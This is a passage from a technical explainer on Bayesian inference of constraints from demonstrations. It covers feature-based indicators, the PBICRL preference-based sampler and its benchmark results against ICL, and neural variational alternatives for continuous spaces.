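Many rules apply to kinds of places rather than single cells. Suppose each of the 400 cells is grass, gravel, water or mud, and the demonstrator's rules forbid whole terrain types. The method then needs only one indicator per type, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible forbidden sets instead of 2⁴⁰⁰ (about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰).

With so few sets, a Markov chain is unnecessary. For a fixed penalty, scoring all 16 on the 20-by-20 grid takes about a tenth of a second. Even with 20 features, scoring every set would take only about two hours. Sampling becomes useful again when each feature has its own penalty. If each feature can have either no penalty or one of 20 penalties, four features give 194,481 combinations, which take 22 minutes to score, and six features take almost a week.

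Features also help with coverage. In the earlier example, the demonstrator walks along a middle row. With one indicator per cell, a single trip raised the probability of being forbidden to only 53% for the neighbouring cells and left the rest at 50%. If the row is paved and every other cell is gravel, a single indicator for gravel lets every step provide evidence about whether gravel is forbidden. One trip then raises that probability to 82% on the 8-by-8 grid and to more than 99.9% on the 40-by-40 grid, where the trip is longer. A planner can also use the result on a new map with the same terrain.

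The planner still needs a grid, but the grid's cells no longer have to match the constraints. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) approximates continuous movement with a table of states and keeps a separate list of possible constraints. With one demonstration per trial, going from 100 to 400 grid cells slightly reduced the error in predicting which constraints the demonstrators would violate, and adding more cells made little further difference. The method returns a single estimate, but if the same holds for sampling, a fairly coarse grid is enough for planning, at least where the constraints are not much smaller than the cells.

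Using features fails when the real rule doesn't depend on any of them. Suppose the only forbidden cell is a hole in the gravel. The demonstrator walks on gravel elsewhere but detours around the hole three times, adding four steps each time. If gravel is allowed, the model gives each detour a probability of 1.8%. If gravel is forbidden, the walks elsewhere are hard to explain. None of the 16 sets fits, but their probabilities still sum to one. The posterior may therefore put almost all its weight on "nothing is forbidden", and the marginals would then show almost no uncertainty.

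The likelihood reveals the problem, because the three detours have a combined probability of about 6 in a million if nothing is forbidden. A user can find such failures by simulating demonstrations from the most probable sets of forbidden states and checking whether they resemble the real ones.

Adding an indicator for each cell, with a prior of 1%, would let the model represent exceptions. If the hole is the only cell that could block the short route, one detour raises its probability to 36% and three raise it to 99.9%. But the indicators bring back the 400 unknowns and the slow mixing around wide gaps.

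### Sorting demonstrations instead of planning

PBICRL, the preference-based sampler of Papadimitriou and Brown, puts its indicators on features and needs no planning solve. A person sorts recorded demonstrations into groups from best to worst, such as safe trips, trips through a mildly bad region and trips through a dangerous one. The method then treats every demonstration in a better group as preferred to every demonstration in a worse one. Sorting 180 demonstrations into three groups of 60 gives 10,800 comparisons.

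The reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features φₖ(s):

r(s) = Σ (wₖ + cₖ pₖ) φₖ(s)

Here wₖ is the known nominal weight of feature k, cₖ is its indicator and pₖ is its penalty. Unlike BICRL, PBICRL has a separate penalty for each feature, so it can represent that hitting a pedestrian is worse than hitting a branch.

Let r̄ᵢ be the average reward per step of demonstration i. The probability that a person prefers i to j is

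P(i ≻ j) = exp(β r̄ᵢ − m) / (exp(β r̄ᵢ − m) + exp(β r̄ⱼ))

where m is a margin that depends on the two groups. With m = 0, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choices. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the comparisons.

Using the average stops long demonstrations from accumulating more reward or penalty just for being long. However, it also shrinks the effect of brief violations, which makes it a poor fit for a rule that nobody should break even once. If a demonstration spends one of its 500 steps in a region with a penalty of −100, its average reward falls by only 0.2. With β = 1, the predicted probability that a person would prefer an otherwise identical safe demonstration is then only 55%.

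The margins address a different weakness: without them, the groups show which violations are worse but not by how much. If one demonstration's average reward is 10 higher than another's, the model without margins already gives it a 99.995% chance of being preferred, and a harsher penalty can hardly raise that. With a margin of 3 and β = 1, the better demonstration's average reward must be 3 higher just to reach 50%, which pushes the inferred penalties further apart.

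To set the margins, a person estimates the ratio of the gaps between the groups. For example, the gap between the second and third groups may be four times the gap between the first and second. Papadimitriou and Brown ran the inference with several candidate margins and kept the ones that best reproduced the estimated ratio. The relative sizes of the penalties therefore depend partly on the person's estimate, not only on the demonstrations.

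The chain uses the same kinds of moves as BICRL's. In the tests with known features, three of every four iterations flip a feature's indicator, and the fourth adds Gaussian noise to a feature's penalty. The paper uses the same symbol for the likelihood and its logarithm, so an implementer could mistakenly use the ratio of the logarithms in the Metropolis rule, which would make the chain accept every worse proposal.

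Each proposal changes one feature, so with 180 demonstrations the program updates 180 averages and recomputes 10,800 comparisons. This takes far less computation than solving a planning problem on even a 10-by-10 grid, and the amount doesn't depend on the environment's size. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) used a similar likelihood to infer rewards in Atari games and drew 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop.

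It is important that proposals take little compute because the steps are small and the chain needs many of them. In the tests with known features, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. At that size, moving a penalty from 0 to −100 would take about 40,000 iterations even if the chain accepted every step in the right direction and none in the wrong one.

The 10,800 comparisons are not independent, because each demonstration appears in 120 of them. Putting one demonstration in the wrong group makes dozens of comparisons wrong. Multiplying the comparisons' probabilities as if they were independent therefore makes the posterior narrower than the 180 labels justify. The most probable constraints may still be right, but the sampled probabilities may not be calibrated.

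### What the PBICRL tests show

In the simplest test, a point moves across a plane to a target, and two regions carry penalties of −10 and −100. The task is to infer which of four features carry a penalty and how large each penalty is. The features are the two regions, closeness to the target, and a negative living reward that applies until the point arrives. With 60 demonstrations in each of three groups and no margins, PBICRL correctly identified the two constraints and estimated penalties close to the true values. Tuning the margins significantly improved the estimates.

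The baseline, Bayesian preference learning, samples a penalty for every feature but has no indicators. It wrongly penalised closeness and the living cost. The living cost applies at almost every step of every demonstration, so it nearly cancels in the comparisons, as the doorway's penalty did in BICRL. The comparisons therefore give the baseline little evidence that this penalty should be zero. PBICRL can remove it by flipping one indicator, although the comparisons barely favour doing so.

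Papadimitriou and Brown also report that, on a simulated robot arm with penalties of −20 and −100, policies based on PBICRL's weights were safer than those based on the baseline's weights.

The other two tests used HalfCheetah and Ant, simulated robots that earn reward by running forwards. In these tests, the chain also had to infer the position beyond which a penalty applied, so it needed a third kind of move that shifts this boundary. The published pseudocode never reaches that move, because its second condition is true whenever the first is false. The code that Papadimitriou and Brown released for all four environments is probably more reliable.

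*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2023) introduced the comparison method, ICL. ICL uses neural networks and alternates between learning a policy and adjusting the constraint until the policy's behaviour matches the expert's. The table gives averages over five runs, with 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations for PBICRL.

| Measure | HalfCheetah | Ant |
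|---|---|---|
| True boundary | 8 | 10 |
| Mean squared error, PBICRL | 0.073 | 0.20 |
| Mean squared error, ICL | 69.74 | 103.37 |
| Running time, PBICRL | 3,298 seconds | 3,165 seconds |
| Running time, ICL | 20,650 seconds | 22,703 seconds |

An error of 69.74 corresponds to a distance of about 8.4, so ICL placed the HalfCheetah boundary roughly where the robot starts. Its error for Ant was similar. PBICRL was typically off by less than half a unit, and by about a tenth of a unit when it had 200 demonstrations per group. PBICRL was also six to seven times as fast as ICL, somewhat less than the order-of-magnitude speedup that Papadimitriou and Brown mention.

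The test did not include BICRL, so these results don't show how PBICRL compares with it. The comparison with ICL is also uneven because the two methods received different data. ICL had 200 good demonstrations, some of which crossed the boundary, with no labels marking which ones did, whereas PBICRL's data identified the bad trips. When good trips stop before the boundary and bad ones cross it, those labels alone nearly reveal where the boundary is. Comparing PBICRL with a simple classifier trained on the same labels would have shown how much the sampler added.

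The main drawback of avoiding the planning solve is that PBICRL needs bad demonstrations. BICRL can learn from safe behaviour because it uses planning to work out what else the demonstrator could have done, whereas PBICRL relies on recorded alternatives. With only one group of demonstrations, PBICRL has nothing to compare, so the likelihood is the same for every set of constraints. A feature that no demonstration touches also keeps its prior probability, however dangerous it is. Bad demonstrations are easy to produce in a simulator, but on a real road somebody would have to break the rules or wait for accidents.

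### Where neural approximations take over

Liu and colleagues say that sampling a constraint set from a continuous state space is computationally intractable, and they consider extending BICRL to such spaces an open problem.

The usual replacement for MCMC sampling is a neural network trained to approximate the posterior. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a variational method in which the network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution for each state-action pair. Training raises the likelihood of the expert's behaviour, while a penalty keeps the distributions close to a prior. Because one network covers all states, evidence about one state affects the estimates for similar states. However, the penalty applies only to states and actions in the data, so elsewhere the uncertainty depends on how the network extrapolates.

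*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses Beta distributions, but applies them to whole trajectories and uses a cautious quantile instead of a random sample. For example, Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) both have a mean of 0.8, but at 90% confidence the method would use about 0.63 for the first and 0.75 for the second. Its network design narrows the distributions as demonstrations accumulate, so the learned constraint becomes less restrictive when there is more evidence that a trajectory is acceptable.

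Sampling can still work in some continuous state spaces. Liu and colleagues list PBICRL as a method for continuous spaces. In HalfCheetah, where the state is continuous, PBICRL's chain has only three unknowns, an indicator, a penalty and a boundary. A neural approximation becomes more attractive when a short list of numbers can't describe the possible constraints, such as when a forbidden region could have any shape in a high-dimensional space.

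Some methods do not infer a distribution over constraints. *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) uses a form of Q-learning, which learns action values from experience, to obtain safe policies from expert trajectories. That may be enough for an agent that only has to act safely on the task it has seen, but it would not help a user decide which of two suspect cells to ask about next.
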